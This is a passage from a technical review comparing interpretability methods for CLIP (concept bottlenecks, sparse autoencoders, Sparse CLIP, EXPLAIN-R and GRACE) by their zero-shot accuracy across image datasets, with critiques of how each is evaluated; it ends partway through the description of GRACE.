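Ozdemir and colleagues ran all three methods with CLIP's smallest ResNet (RN50) as the image encoder. Besides CUB, they used CIFAR-100, the full ImageNet-1k, the hundred-class subset ImageNet-100, and Places365, a dataset of scenes such as swamps and bookstores. In each dataset, 80% of the classes were "seen", meaning that EZPC trained on their images, and 20% were "unseen". All the classes were candidates for every test image. The summary score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on seen classes, *S*, and unseen classes, *U*:

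$$H = \frac{2SU}{S+U}$$

*H* is always closer to the lower of *S* and *U*, so a method can't get a high *H* by doing well only on the classes it trained on. Each cell below gives *S*, *U* and *H* in percent.

| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | Z-CBM | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 37.0 / 45.4 / **40.8** | 36.5 / 44.9 / **40.3** | 31.9 / 42.5 / **36.5** | 24.8 / 29.8 / **27.0** |
| ImageNet-100 | 68.0 / 70.7 / **69.3** | 67.5 / 69.0 / **68.2** | 59.2 / 57.9 / **58.5** | 37.1 / 40.9 / **38.9** |
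| ImageNet-1k | 51.3 / 54.8 / **53.0** | 46.8 / 49.4 / **48.1** | 43.9 / 48.6 / **46.2** | 27.5 / 33.1 / **30.0** |
| CUB | 46.8 / 48.1 / **47.4** | 45.7 / 47.3 / **46.5** | 18.3 / 19.5 / **18.9** | 10.0 / 5.3 / **7.0** |
| Places365 | 35.0 / 37.5 / **36.2** | 33.9 / 36.6 / **35.2** | 34.9 / 36.5 / **35.7** | 27.6 / 28.8 / **28.2** |

The next table gives retained accuracy, calculated from the harmonic means, and EZPC's prediction agreement with CLIP.

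| Dataset | EZPC | Z-CBM | SpLiCE | EZPC's prediction agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 89% | 66% | 80% |
| ImageNet-100 | 98% | 84% | 56% | 93% |
| ImageNet-1k | 91% | 87% | 57% | 72% |
| CUB | 98% | 40% | 15% | 84% |
| Places365 | 97% | 99% | 78% | 80% |

EZPC and Z-CBM perform almost equally well on ImageNet-1k, but EZPC scores more than twice as high on the bird dataset, and Z-CBM is half a point ahead on Places365. Someone who saw only the ImageNet-1k results and wanted to avoid training might reasonably choose Z-CBM. However, ImageNet-1k is EZPC's worst result and one of Z-CBM's better ones, so relying on it would mean underestimating EZPC on birds and overestimating Z-CBM.

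A floor effect can't explain the low figures on CUB, because CLIP scores about 47% there and guessing would give 0.5%. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in another concept-based method. That method came close to CLIP across seven datasets overall, but in the zero-shot test on CUB it reached only 36.3%, against 62.3% for CLIP.

The harmonic mean makes SpLiCE's loss on CUB look somewhat larger than it was. If every species has the same number of test images, SpLiCE's accuracy over all 200 species is 0.8 × 10.0 + 0.2 × 5.3 = 9.1%. CLIP's is 47.1%, so SpLiCE retains 19% of CLIP's accuracy, compared with 15% when calculated from harmonic means. SpLiCE did not train on the seen classes, so its lower score on the unseen ones can't come from failing to generalise from them. Those 40 species may be harder to describe in common words.

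EZPC's agreement with CLIP is well below its retained accuracy on every dataset. Ozdemir and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions and got tiny values, such as 0.000007 on CIFAR-100, where a fifth of the predictions differed. The values are probably so small because their formula omits the large constant by which CLIP multiplies its similarities. Without it, a difference of 0.1 in similarity changes a class's probability by only about 10%. Both models' distributions are then nearly flat, so the divergence is small even when their top classes differ.

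### Unequal help for the three methods

Ozdemir and colleagues trained a separate EZPC matrix for each dataset, using images from that dataset. For CUB, they combined the phrases GPT-3 had written from the bird names with the phrases for ImageNet, which gave EZPC both specialised and general terms. They also raised *λ* from 1 to 5 on CUB and Places365 because this gave better results. They ran SpLiCE and Z-CBM with the official code and default settings. Bhalla and colleagues designed SpLiCE to work without training, so it could not be adapted to birds as EZPC was.

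EZPC's training mostly carried over to unseen classes. On CUB, EZPC lost 1.1 points on seen species and 0.8 on unseen ones. The loss was clearly larger on unseen classes only in ImageNet-100 (1.7 points, against 0.5 on seen classes) and ImageNet-1k (5.4 against 4.5). But the unseen birds appear in the same kind of photograph as the seen ones, and GPT-3 had their names when it wrote the phrases. The test therefore covers new classes within a familiar dataset, which is easier than a new kind of image.

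The methods also differ in how many concepts they use to describe an image. EZPC adds up the contributions of all its concepts, nearly 5,000 on ImageNet. On ImageNet-100, an average of 490 concepts per image contributed more than 0.01 to the score. SpLiCE is meant to use 5 to 20 words, though it needed far more to match CLIP on ImageNet. Some of the accuracy gap between EZPC and SpLiCE therefore comes from keeping SpLiCE's descriptions short enough to read. Comparing the two methods' accuracy at the same number of active concepts would separate this effect from the other causes of the gap.

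Z-CBM's result on CUB is harder to explain, because Yamaguchi and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy when they tested it on birds. With a small vision transformer (ViT-B/32), Z-CBM scored 51.75% and CLIP 51.80%. On ImageNet, Z-CBM was slightly ahead of CLIP, at 62.70% against 61.88%. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite an earlier release of the bird dataset, but CLIP's accuracy is similar in the two papers, so a much harder test probably doesn't explain why retained accuracy fell from 100% to 40%.

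The concept bank may be part of the explanation. When Yamaguchi and colleagues used only the 45,000 phrases from Flickr30k captions, Z-CBM kept 99% of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but 90% on birds. A small bank therefore lowers accuracy more on birds than on ImageNet, though far less than in Ozdemir and colleagues' table. The default *λ* may also suit the vision transformer's embeddings better than the ResNet's. Until someone runs both encoders with the same bank and tunes *λ* for each, the 40% is best treated as the result of one configuration, not a limit of the method.

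### Training on ImageNet-100 and testing elsewhere

EZPC lost part of its advantage in a transfer test. Ozdemir and colleagues trained it on ImageNet-100 images and tested it on CIFAR-100 and CUB without further training. They ran each test twice, first with only the test dataset's classes as candidates and then with the ImageNet-100 classes added.

| Test images | Candidate classes | CLIP | EZPC | Retained accuracy |
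|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 38.7% | 36.3% | 94% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 | 26.6% | 29.6% | 111% |
| CUB | CUB | 47.1% | 46.1% | 98% |
| CUB | CUB and ImageNet-100 | 45.8% | 44.8% | 98% |

EZPC kept as much accuracy on the CUB bird dataset without training on its images as it had after training on them, so those images can't be the main reason for its success there. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy loss grew from half a point to 2.4 points.

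With only CIFAR-100's classes as candidates, EZPC was less accurate than CLIP. Adding the ImageNet-100 names lowered CLIP's accuracy by 12.1 points and EZPC's by 6.7, probably because EZPC chose the added names less often. The 111% therefore doesn't mean that EZPC recognised the objects better than CLIP.

EZPC trained only on ImageNet-100 images, but a workshop version of the paper reports that Ozdemir and colleagues built the concept space from the class names and concepts of both ImageNet-100 and CUB. This weakens the test, because the CUB names show which directions between class texts the training has to preserve. A stricter test would withhold the target dataset's names and concepts until after training.

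ImageNet-100 also contains birds, such as the lorikeet, and both target datasets consist of ordinary photographs. The test doesn't show what would happen with satellite images or textures. Finding out would take little compute with EZPC, which needs 5.90 milliseconds per image on an H100 GPU, compared with 5.77 for CLIP, 339 for SpLiCE and 542 for Z-CBM. At those speeds, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take five minutes with EZPC, 4.7 hours with SpLiCE and 7.5 hours with Z-CBM, which may discourage people from running the slower methods on a broad test suite.

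### Higher accuracy with less relevant concepts

EZPC's accuracy depends heavily on *λ*. These are the harmonic means on ImageNet-100, where CLIP scores 69.3%:

| *λ* | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 35.8% | 63.0% | 68.2% | 69.5% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

Any *λ* from 10 upwards gives higher accuracy than 1, but a high *λ* may make the explanations worse. Ozdemir and colleagues compared explanations for a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. With *λ* at 1, the leading concepts were "a vibrant blue color", "a blue body" and "a small songbird". With *λ* at 100, the top concept was "a whiptail lizard", and the list also included "a radiator cap", "a corset" and "a pantograph on the roof". One photograph is weak evidence, but there is a mathematical reason to expect this pattern.

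Treating the embeddings as row vectors, the score for class *k* is

$$\text{score}_k = vA\,(t_kA)^\top = v\,(AA^\top)\,t_k^\top$$

The predictions therefore depend on *A* only through *AA*<sup>⊤</sup>. Now take any rotation *R* of the concept space, for which *RR*<sup>⊤</sup> is the identity matrix, and replace *A* with *AR*:

$$(AR)(AR)^\top = A\,RR^\top A^\top = AA^\top$$

Every score stays the same, although each column is now a mixture of the old ones. Swapping the labels of two columns, such as "feathers" and "metal", also changes no prediction. Accuracy, prediction agreement and the reconstruction loss can't detect either change. Only the matching loss ties the columns to their names, and a large *λ* gives it little weight. When Ozdemir and colleagues removed the matching loss, the harmonic mean was 69.3%, the same as CLIP's.

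Concept-based classifiers have a more general version of this problem. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) cites earlier findings that even random, irrelevant concepts can keep accuracy high as the number of concepts approaches the embedding dimension. Those findings concern classifiers trained on labelled examples, but the formula suggests that EZPC could have the same problem. EZPC reproduces CLIP's predictions exactly if *AA*<sup>⊤</sup> is a multiple of the identity matrix, and a large enough set of random directions approximately meets this condition.

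A test with smaller vocabularies supports the same conclusion. Ozdemir and colleagues trained EZPC on random selections from the 4,751 ImageNet phrases. With 1,000 phrases, the harmonic mean was 67.2%, or 97% of CLIP's. With 250, it fell to 55.8%, since 250 columns can't cover all 1,024 dimensions of the ResNet's embeddings. The number of phrases therefore seems to matter a good deal for accuracy, perhaps more than which phrases they are.

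It is uncertain whether the columns still match their names at *λ* = 1. The average cosine similarity between a trained column and its own phrase was 0.65, which Ozdemir and colleagues take as a sign that the meaning survived. But two different phrases have an average similarity of 0.69, so a column is typically less similar to its own phrase than two phrases are to each other. The meaning could still have survived if training mainly changed the direction that all the phrases share. Checking whether each column is closer to its own phrase than to the other 4,750 would be more informative.

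The examples are mixed too. The images that most strongly activated "large wings" were all of birds, which suggests this column kept its meaning. For the cardinal, a red bird, the leading concepts included "a red crest on the head" but also "a checkered or solid red sauce" and "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs.

### Removing the most important concepts

Ozdemir and colleagues also tested whether the concepts in an explanation affect the prediction. They subtracted the largest concept contributions from the class score and counted how often this changed the predicted class on 5,000 ImageNet-100 images. Removing the top concept changed 5.9% of the predictions, and removing the top ten changed 16.9%. Removing ten random concepts changed only 1.4%. They conclude that CLIP itself uses these concept directions to make decisions.

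That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The score is a sum, so removing its ten largest terms is bound to lower it more than removing ten random ones. The test also removes terms from EZPC's score, not CLIP's, and the two models disagree on 7% of ImageNet-100 images. Finally, the test doesn't use the concepts' names, so shuffling them would give the same percentages.

The result also shows that a ten-concept explanation covers little of the prediction, since 83% of the predictions stayed the same without the ten concepts that a user would see. The reverse test would keep only the ten largest contributions for each class and measure accuracy again. It would show whether those ten are enough to produce the prediction, and it would limit the length of EZPC's explanations much like SpLiCE already limits its own.

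## Sparse autoencoders and Sparse CLIP on twelve datasets

SpLiCE, Z-CBM and EZPC describe images in phrases that somebody has to supply. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features from CLIP's activations, so a missing species name can't limit it in the same way. But it learns from a particular collection of images, usually ImageNet, and may reconstruct other kinds of image less well. Researchers at Meta tested one SAE on twelve datasets and found that accuracy fell by 1.3 points on ImageNet but 3.8 on photographs of flowers.

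### Inserting an SAE into the image encoder

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a vector, called a token. It adds one more vector, the class token, which gathers information from the patches as the tokens pass through the layers. Each layer adds its output to the vectors it received, and this running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, CLIP drops the patch tokens and multiplies the class token by a matrix to get the image embedding.

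An SAE can go after any layer. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, placed theirs, PatchSAE, after the eleventh of the twelve layers in a ViT-B/16, a CLIP model with patches 16 pixels wide. It takes an activation *x* of 768 numbers and computes 49,152 features and a reconstruction:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b$$

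ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and the constant vectors to minimise

$$\|\hat{x} - x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)$$

As in SpLiCE, the second term pushes most features to zero. A top-k SAE omits this term and instead keeps the *k* largest features for each token, setting the rest to zero.

The reconstruction replaces the original activation, and the remaining layers turn it into an image embedding. CLIP then classifies the image by comparing this embedding with the unchanged class texts.

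Some experiments add the reconstruction error *x* − *x̂* back after editing the features. With no features edited, the model then behaves exactly like the original, so such an experiment can't measure how much the reconstruction lowers accuracy. When Joseph and colleagues steered CLIP with SAEs, switching off random features left accuracy on a bird dataset at exactly the original 68.81% in most layers, which suggests that they added the error back.

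### Why a close reconstruction can classify badly

Papers on SAEs usually report explained variance, which compares the reconstruction error with the spread of the activations around their mean:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

The value can be high despite a serious loss. Suppose activations vary in only two directions, with differences in the background accounting for 98% of the variance and the difference between two species of flower accounting for the other 2%.

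| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Background variance kept | 100% | 70% |
| Species variance kept | 0% | 100% |
| Explained variance | 98% | 71% |
| Accuracy at telling the species apart | 50%, by guessing | Same as the original |

An SAE trained to minimise the error on ImageNet is likely to use its features for whatever varies most among ImageNet's photographs. For a subject that is rare in ImageNet, it may end up closer to A.

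Explained variance also depends on which tokens the calculation includes. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) released an open-source toolkit for studying vision models and more than 80 SAEs, including SAEs trained on ImageNet for every layer of a CLIP ViT-B/32. Each layer of this model has 49 patch tokens and one class token. At the last layer, one SAE explains 98.4% of the variance across all 50 tokens, but the patch tokens can no longer affect the embedding. Another SAE, for patch tokens only, explains 99% of the variance at that layer and recovers 100% of the loss, but replacing those tokens with zeros would also recover 100%.

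The layer matters as well. These are the results for SAEs that reconstruct only the class token and use a penalty on the features:

| Layer (of 12) | Explained variance | Cosine similarity of the final outputs | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 76% | 0.991 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 74% | 0.982 | 99.5% |
| 11 | 74% | 0.965 | 99.1% |
| 12 | 65% | 0.896 | 84.2% |

Explained variance is almost the same at layers 9 to 11, but the final output differs more from the original. The patch tokens pass through unchanged in this test, so the later layers can probably restore some of what the class token lost. After layer 12, no layers remain to do this.

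The loss is an unreliable guide to accuracy too. In *Prisma*, zeroing the last layer gives a loss of about 6.908. That is the natural logarithm of 1,000, the loss of a classifier that gives each of ImageNet's thousand classes the same probability. The intact model's loss is 6.762, which is barely better, although CLIP models of this size get most ImageNet images right. The likely reason is that the calculation leaves out the large constant by which CLIP multiplies its similarities. The loss is then roughly

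$$\ln 1000 - (s_{\text{true}} - \bar{s})$$

where *s*<sub>true</sub> is the image's similarity to the correct class text and *s̄* is its average similarity to all thousand. This measures how far the correct class is ahead of the average class, but the prediction depends on how far it is ahead of its closest rival. In the following invented example, the loss improves and the prediction becomes wrong.

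| | Original | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "Norwich terrier" (correct) | **0.30** | 0.32 |
| Similarity to "Norfolk terrier" | 0.28 | **0.33** |
| Average similarity to all classes | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Approximate loss | 6.76 | 6.74 |

This may help explain an odd result. At the last layer, a top-k SAE that used only 64 features for the class token explained 84% of the variance and lowered the loss from 6.7622 to 6.7578. The SAE that explained 98.4% of the variance across all tokens raised the loss slightly, to 6.765. Joseph and colleagues suggest that reconstruction may remove noise from the activations. They could be right, but a lower value of this loss doesn't show that accuracy rose.

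Lim and colleagues report that replacing CLIP's activations with PatchSAE's reconstructions improved its contrastive loss from 1.962 to 1.885 but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 68.25% to 64.82%.

### Evaluations on ImageNet

The PatchSAE figures give a retained accuracy of 95%. *Prisma* reports no zero-shot accuracies for its CLIP SAEs, and a third evaluation used a classifier trained on labelled images.

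| | PatchSAE | Prisma | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP model | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16 |
| What the SAE reconstructs | All tokens after layer 11 of 12 | Class token, patches or both, at every layer | The final embedding |
| Images for training the SAE | ImageNet | ImageNet | CC3M, captioned images from the web |
| Main measures | Zero-shot accuracy | Explained variance and loss | Agreement of a trained classifier |

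Lim and colleagues argue that PatchSAE's features carry over to other datasets. For example, a feature for hockey and skating responded only weakly to pictures of flowers and pets, but in a food dataset it picked out a photograph with a hockey game in the background. This is decent evidence that the feature keeps its meaning, but it doesn't show that the features together contain enough information to tell one kind of flower from another.

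Lim and colleagues ran classification tests on eleven datasets, but for a different purpose. They used labelled training images to find the features that were active most often in each class. They then measured accuracy with only those features kept, or only those removed. Removing a class's top features lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number at random, so these features matter for classification. However, picking the right class's features for a test image seems to require knowing its class. If so, the selection reveals part of the answer, and accuracy with only the top features isn't a fair zero-shot score.

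*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) describes a similar test, also on eleven datasets. With only the top 10 or 50 concepts, SAE versions of CLIP beat the original on satellite images (EuroSAT) and textures (DTD). On several datasets, accuracy fell when all 49,152 concepts were available. The paper presents the gains as evidence that the learned concepts generalise to unfamiliar images. If its selection of concepts also depends on the true class, leaked labels could produce the same pattern. The score with all concepts is therefore safer to compare with CLIP's.

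The third method in the table, from Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, gets its name from Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE makes several reconstructions of the same embedding during training. The first uses the 64 largest features, the next 128, and so on up to all 6,144. If *x̂<sub>i</sub>* is the reconstruction at step *i*, the loss is

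$$\sum_i \alpha_i \|x - \hat{x}_i\|^2$$

The weights *α<sub>i</sub>* can be equal, or they can be "reverse" weights, which give more weight to reconstructions with few features. With either choice, the strongest features should give a rough version of the image and the weaker ones should add detail.

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs. They then gave it the reconstructed embeddings and counted how often it chose the same class as before. Their "accuracy" is therefore prediction agreement, and it involves no class texts. These are some of their results for ViT-L/14 with 6,144 features:

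| SAE | Unexplained variance | Cosine similarity | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, strong penalty | 18.5% | 0.928 | 93.6% |
| Top-k, *k* = 64 | 17.2% | 0.912 | 93.0% |
| Top-k, *k* = 256 | 1.1% | 0.994 | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, reverse weights | 0.7% | 0.997 | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 0.2% | 0.999 | 99.5% |

Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that reconstruction quality and agreement correlate well, so they left out the classifier test for the smaller CLIP model. The two do correlate over this wide range, but the first SAE agrees with the original slightly more often than the second despite leaving more variance unexplained. The third and fourth agree with the original equally often, although the fourth leaves less variance unexplained. The fourth's class probabilities are even slightly further from the original's, with a KL divergence of 3.13 millionths against 2.71 for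 the third. Reconstruction error is therefore useful for identifying a bad SAE but much less useful for choosing between two decent ones.

All five rows also describe ImageNet photographs, and reconstruction can get much worse on other inputs. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave the same SAEs the embeddings of captions, unexplained variance rose from 17% to 76% for the top-k SAE with *k* = 64 and from 0.7% to 6.0% for the Matryoshka SAE with reverse weights. Captions differ from ImageNet photographs much more than pictures of flowers or satellite images do, so these figures probably overstate the increase on a new image dataset, but they suggest that some SAEs reconstruct unfamiliar inputs far better than others.

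High agreement is also less impressive when the description uses many features. With reverse weights, about 17% of the Matryoshka SAE's features are active for a typical image, or roughly 1,050, while the embedding they describe has only 768 numbers.

Every experiment in *ClasSAE* (2026), which describes SAEs trained to link their features to classes, still uses CLIP embeddings of ImageNet images. *Beyond Interpretability* uses nine datasets, including CIFAR-100 and the bird dataset CUB. It also separates the effect of reconstructing an activation from the effect of strengthening selected features, which a single accuracy figure would combine.

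### A Prisma SAE on twelve datasets

*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative to SAEs and also contains the widest test of an SAE. As a baseline, it classifies images from the reconstructions of a Prisma SAE for the last layer of ViT-B/32. The twelve datasets are ImageNet, five variants of it, five fine-grained datasets and the scene dataset SUN397. The ImageNet-V2 scores below are approximate values derived from the published averages.

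| Dataset | CLIP | With the SAE | Loss in points | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 67.5% | 1.3 | 98% |
| ImageNet-V2 | about 59% | about 59% | about 0 | about 100% |
| ObjectNet | 53.5% | 52.4% | 1.1 | 98% |
| ImageNet-A | 29.4% | 28.0% | 1.4 | 95% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.8% | 76.8% | 1.0 | 99% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 56.4% | 55.7% | 0.7 | 99% |
| Food-101 | 85.5% | 84.5% | 1.0 | 99% |
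| Oxford Flowers | 73.3% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 95% |
| Oxford Pets | 89.6% | 89.1% | 0.5 | 99% |
| Stanford Cars | 86.1% | 85.0% | 1.1 | 99% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 24.6% | 22.9% | 1.7 | 93% |
| SUN397 | 67.8% | 66.0% | 1.8 | 97% |

Qin and colleagues write that the SAE generalises well across domains but loses 1 to 2% of performance. That is a fair description of most rows, but testing on a single dataset could be misleading. The loss on flowers is 3.8 points, almost three times the loss on ImageNet, while the loss on pets is only half a point. On a test of a few thousand images, a half-point loss could be due to chance, but a 3.8-point loss is too large for that.

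The five ImageNet variants add little to the ImageNet result. Accuracy fell by no more than 1.4 points on any of them, as one would expect if the SAE keeps the directions that separate ImageNet's class names. The larger losses were on datasets with different class names.

The SAE's training images offer a plausible explanation. ImageNet has many dog classes, so an SAE trained on it would probably learn features for breeds, and Oxford Pets consists of dog and cat breeds. ImageNet has very few flower classes. But the explanation doesn't fit Stanford Cars, where accuracy fell by only 1.1 points even though ImageNet doesn't distinguish between the car models either. One could test the explanation by training a second SAE on a broader set of images and checking whether the loss on flowers shrinks.

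The SAE in this test was not very sparse. Qin and colleagues report that 2.8% of its 49,152 features were active, which is nearly 1,400 and again more than the 768 numbers in the activation. The closest match among the last-layer SAEs in *Prisma* was trained on all tokens, has an average of 1,405 active features and explains 98.4% of the variance. If they tested that one, an SAE that explains almost all of the variance lost 5% of CLIP's accuracy on flowers. The top-k version with 64 active features would be much easier to interpret, and its accuracy on the twelve datasets would be more useful to know.

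### Which model was the baseline?

Qin and colleagues label the original model "OpenAI ViT-B/32", but its scores look wrong for that model. Lim and colleagues measured 68.25% on ImageNet with OpenAI's ViT-B/16, which divides images into smaller patches and is normally more accurate than ViT-B/32. The ViT-B/32 that Yamaguchi and colleagues used for Z-CBM scored 61.88%.

The Stanford Cars results are an even clearer sign. Lim and colleagues split the dataset's classes into two halves and tested OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on each, which makes the task easier because the model has fewer names to choose from. It scored 53.45% on one half and 66.46% on the other. A smaller OpenAI model could hardly reach 86.1% when choosing among all the names.

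*Prisma* calls the model "CLIP-ViT-B-32" without naming specific weights. The toolkit can load models from OpenCLIP, whose developers and users have trained the same architecture on other web data, so the baseline is probably one of those models.

The mistake makes little difference to the retained accuracies. An SAE learns the activations of one particular set of weights and would reconstruct another model's badly. The version with the SAE scored 85.0% on cars, so the SAE must have been trained on the model it was inserted into. The baseline's scores are so close to that version's on every dataset that the baseline is almost certainly the same model. The label does matter when comparing these scores with results for OpenAI's model in other papers.

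### Training CLIP to be sparse from the start

Qin and colleagues' own method makes two changes to CLIP before training begins. The last matrix of each encoder produces a much longer embedding, and a ReLU sets all of its negative numbers to zero. With *h* for the output of the image encoder before the last matrix and *g* for that of the text encoder, the embeddings are

$$v = \text{ReLU}(P_{\text{image}}\,h), \qquad t = \text{ReLU}(P_{\text{text}}\,g)$$

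In the main experiment, Sparse CLIP's embeddings have 55,296 dimensions, 72 times as many as the usual 768. The training objective is still the contrastive one, with no reconstruction error and no penalty on active features.

Most of the numbers become zero anyway, because training has to switch features off to push mismatched pairs apart. In an ordinary embedding, positive and negative products can cancel out, so an image and an unrelated text can have a cosine similarity of zero even when every number is active. Products of non-negative numbers can't cancel, so the similarity is zero only when the image and text share no active numbers. For example, the image embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) has a similarity of 0.96 to the text (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and zero to the text (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8).

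In small-scale trials with 15 million image-text pairs, adding a ReLU and lengthening the embedding worked well together. The ReLU alone lowered accuracy on ImageNet, and the longer embedding alone didn't raise it. Forcing sparsity from the first step, with a penalty or a top-k rule, gave worse results than letting it develop during training.

CLIP multiplies its similarities by a constant that it learns up to a fixed limit. Lowering this limit left fewer features active, which Qin and colleagues say they can't fully explain. One possible reason is that with a smaller constant, the model needs a larger gap in similarity to be equally confident, so mismatched pairs have to share even fewer features. Of the two large models, Sparse has a limit of 50 and 0.66% of its features active (about 365), while Sparse+ has a limit of 40 and 0.47% active (about 260).

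Images and texts share the same features, so words can be used to label each feature. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 English words through the text encoder of Sparse+ and named each feature after the words that activated it most. The "dog" feature also responds to photographs of dogs, to logos and to the written word "dog".

The Clarity score measures readability as the average similarity between images that activate the same feature. On ImageNet, Sparse+ scored 0.559, Sparse 0.549 and the Prisma SAE 0.519, while the baseline for the whole dataset was 0.485.

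### Comparing two separately trained models

To find out how much sparsity reduces zero-shot accuracy, Qin and colleagues also trained an ordinary, dense ViT-L/14. They trained all three models on the same 2.2 billion image-text pairs. This comparison measures something different from the test of the Prisma SAE.

An SAE describes an existing model, so if accuracy falls, the description omits something the model uses. Sparse CLIP is a separate model, so it doesn't explain why its dense counterpart, or OpenAI's CLIP, labelled a photograph "fox". Qin and colleagues acknowledge that findings about the sparse models don't transfer directly to existing dense ones. The accuracy difference measures how much accuracy a developer would lose by using an interpretable model in place of an opaque one. Prediction agreement would mean little here, because two dense models trained from different random starting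 points would also disagree on some images.

The models differ in more than the ReLU. The wider matrix adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether any gains come from those parameters. Extra parameters alone are an unlikely explanation, because longer embeddings without a ReLU brought no improvement in the small-scale trials, but a wide dense model at full size would be a better control. Qin and colleagues also report only one run of each model, so it is unclear whether a difference of half a point is larger than the usual variation between runs.

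The conclusion that SAEs lose accuracy while Sparse CLIP keeps it is based on an uneven comparison. The SAE was inserted into a ViT-B/32, while the Sparse CLIP models use the much larger ViT-L/14 and were trained on different data. Fitting an SAE to the dense ViT-L/14 and testing it on the same twelve datasets would allow a fair comparison.

### Different tests, different verdicts

Here are the main results for the dense model and the two sparse ones. The last four rows use MSCOCO, whose photographs have captions and boxes around the objects.

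| Test | Dense | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | **78.0%** | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Average of ImageNet and its five variants | 75.1% | **75.6%** | 75.1% |
| Average of the other six datasets | 80.4% | **81.0%** | 79.9% |
| Naming the object in a box | 53.3% | 55.5% | **56.0%** |
| Finding the image for a caption | **45.5%** | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding a caption for the image | **62.7%** | 59.9% | 57.0% |
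| Finding a caption, right answer in the top five | **83.2%** | 83.0% | 80.5% |

On ImageNet alone, sparsity appears to lower accuracy by about a point. The two averages suggest no loss and possibly a gain, which is how Qin and colleagues present their results. Sparse is clearly better than the dense model with boxes but clearly worse with captions.

The averages need a closer look, because a single dataset accounts for most of each gain:

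| Dataset | Dense | Sparse | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | −0.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.5% | 70.2% | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | 75.9% | 77.2% | +1.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 67.8% | 71.9% | +4.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 90.6% | 91.0% | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 67.1% | 66.5% | −0.6 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 50.8% | 53.7% | +2.9 |

In the first group, the average of the five datasets other than ImageNet-A fell from 76.6% to 76.4%. In the second group, accuracy stayed the same on pets and cars and fell 0.2 points on scenes, so the gain comes almost entirely from aircraft, with a small contribution from food. Sparse+ scored 48.5% on aircraft, 2.3 points below the dense model. The two sparse models are similar but differ by more than five points on aircraft, so the gain there is weak evidence that sparsity helps.

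The retrieval results are more consistent. Sparse found the right image for a caption 96% as often as the dense model, and Sparse+ only 92% as often. The sparser model did better in the box test. Qin and colleagues suggest that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of a picture. That would help with a box around one object but hurt with MSCOCO's captions, which often mention several things. Most classification datasets also label one main subject per image, so adding more of them to the test would probably not reveal the loss in retrieval.

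## GRACE and EXPLAIN-R: fitted on ImageNet, tested on flowers and food

EXPLAIN-R and GRACE both learn from ImageNet photographs to rebuild CLIP's image embeddings out of words, and can then do the same for other images without further training. EXPLAIN-R is more accurate on ImageNet. On photographs of flowers, GRACE is twice as accurate as EXPLAIN-R but still loses half of CLIP's accuracy.

### EXPLAIN-R: concepts from captions

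*Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* (Hoang-Xuan, Wei and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduced EXPLAIN-R. A second model, BLIP-2, writes ten captions for each image. EXPLAIN-R counts how often each entry in its concept vocabulary occurs in those captions, then combines the concepts linearly into a reconstructed embedding. The ImageNet vocabulary has 18,490 entries, also drawn from BLIP-2's captions.

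Training doesn't force the reconstructed embedding *z̃* to lie close to the original *z*. It tries to keep the same similarities to texts. For image *i* and the captions *t<sub>j</sub>* in a training batch, CLIP's similarities become probabilities:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot t_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_i \cdot t_k/\tau)}$$

The constant *τ* is small, so the closest captions get most of the probability. Training reduces the KL divergence between these probabilities and those computed in the same way from the reconstructed embeddings. It does this both from images to captions and from captions to images.

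This aim is sensible because zero-shot classification depends only on similarities between images and texts. But training covers only the captions it uses, so if those are all "a pink flower", the reconstructed embeddings don't have to distinguish two pink species.

### GRACE: similarities between images

GRACE, the method that Peirone and colleagues propose, takes its concepts from CLIP itself. It first computes the similarity *a<sub>j</sub>* between the image embedding and each concept's text embedding *c<sub>j</sub>*. A small network then reads the image embedding and returns a number *g<sub>j</sub>* between 0 and 1 for each concept, which works as a volume control. The remaining steps turn the adjusted similarities into weights that add up to 1, and the weights into an embedding:

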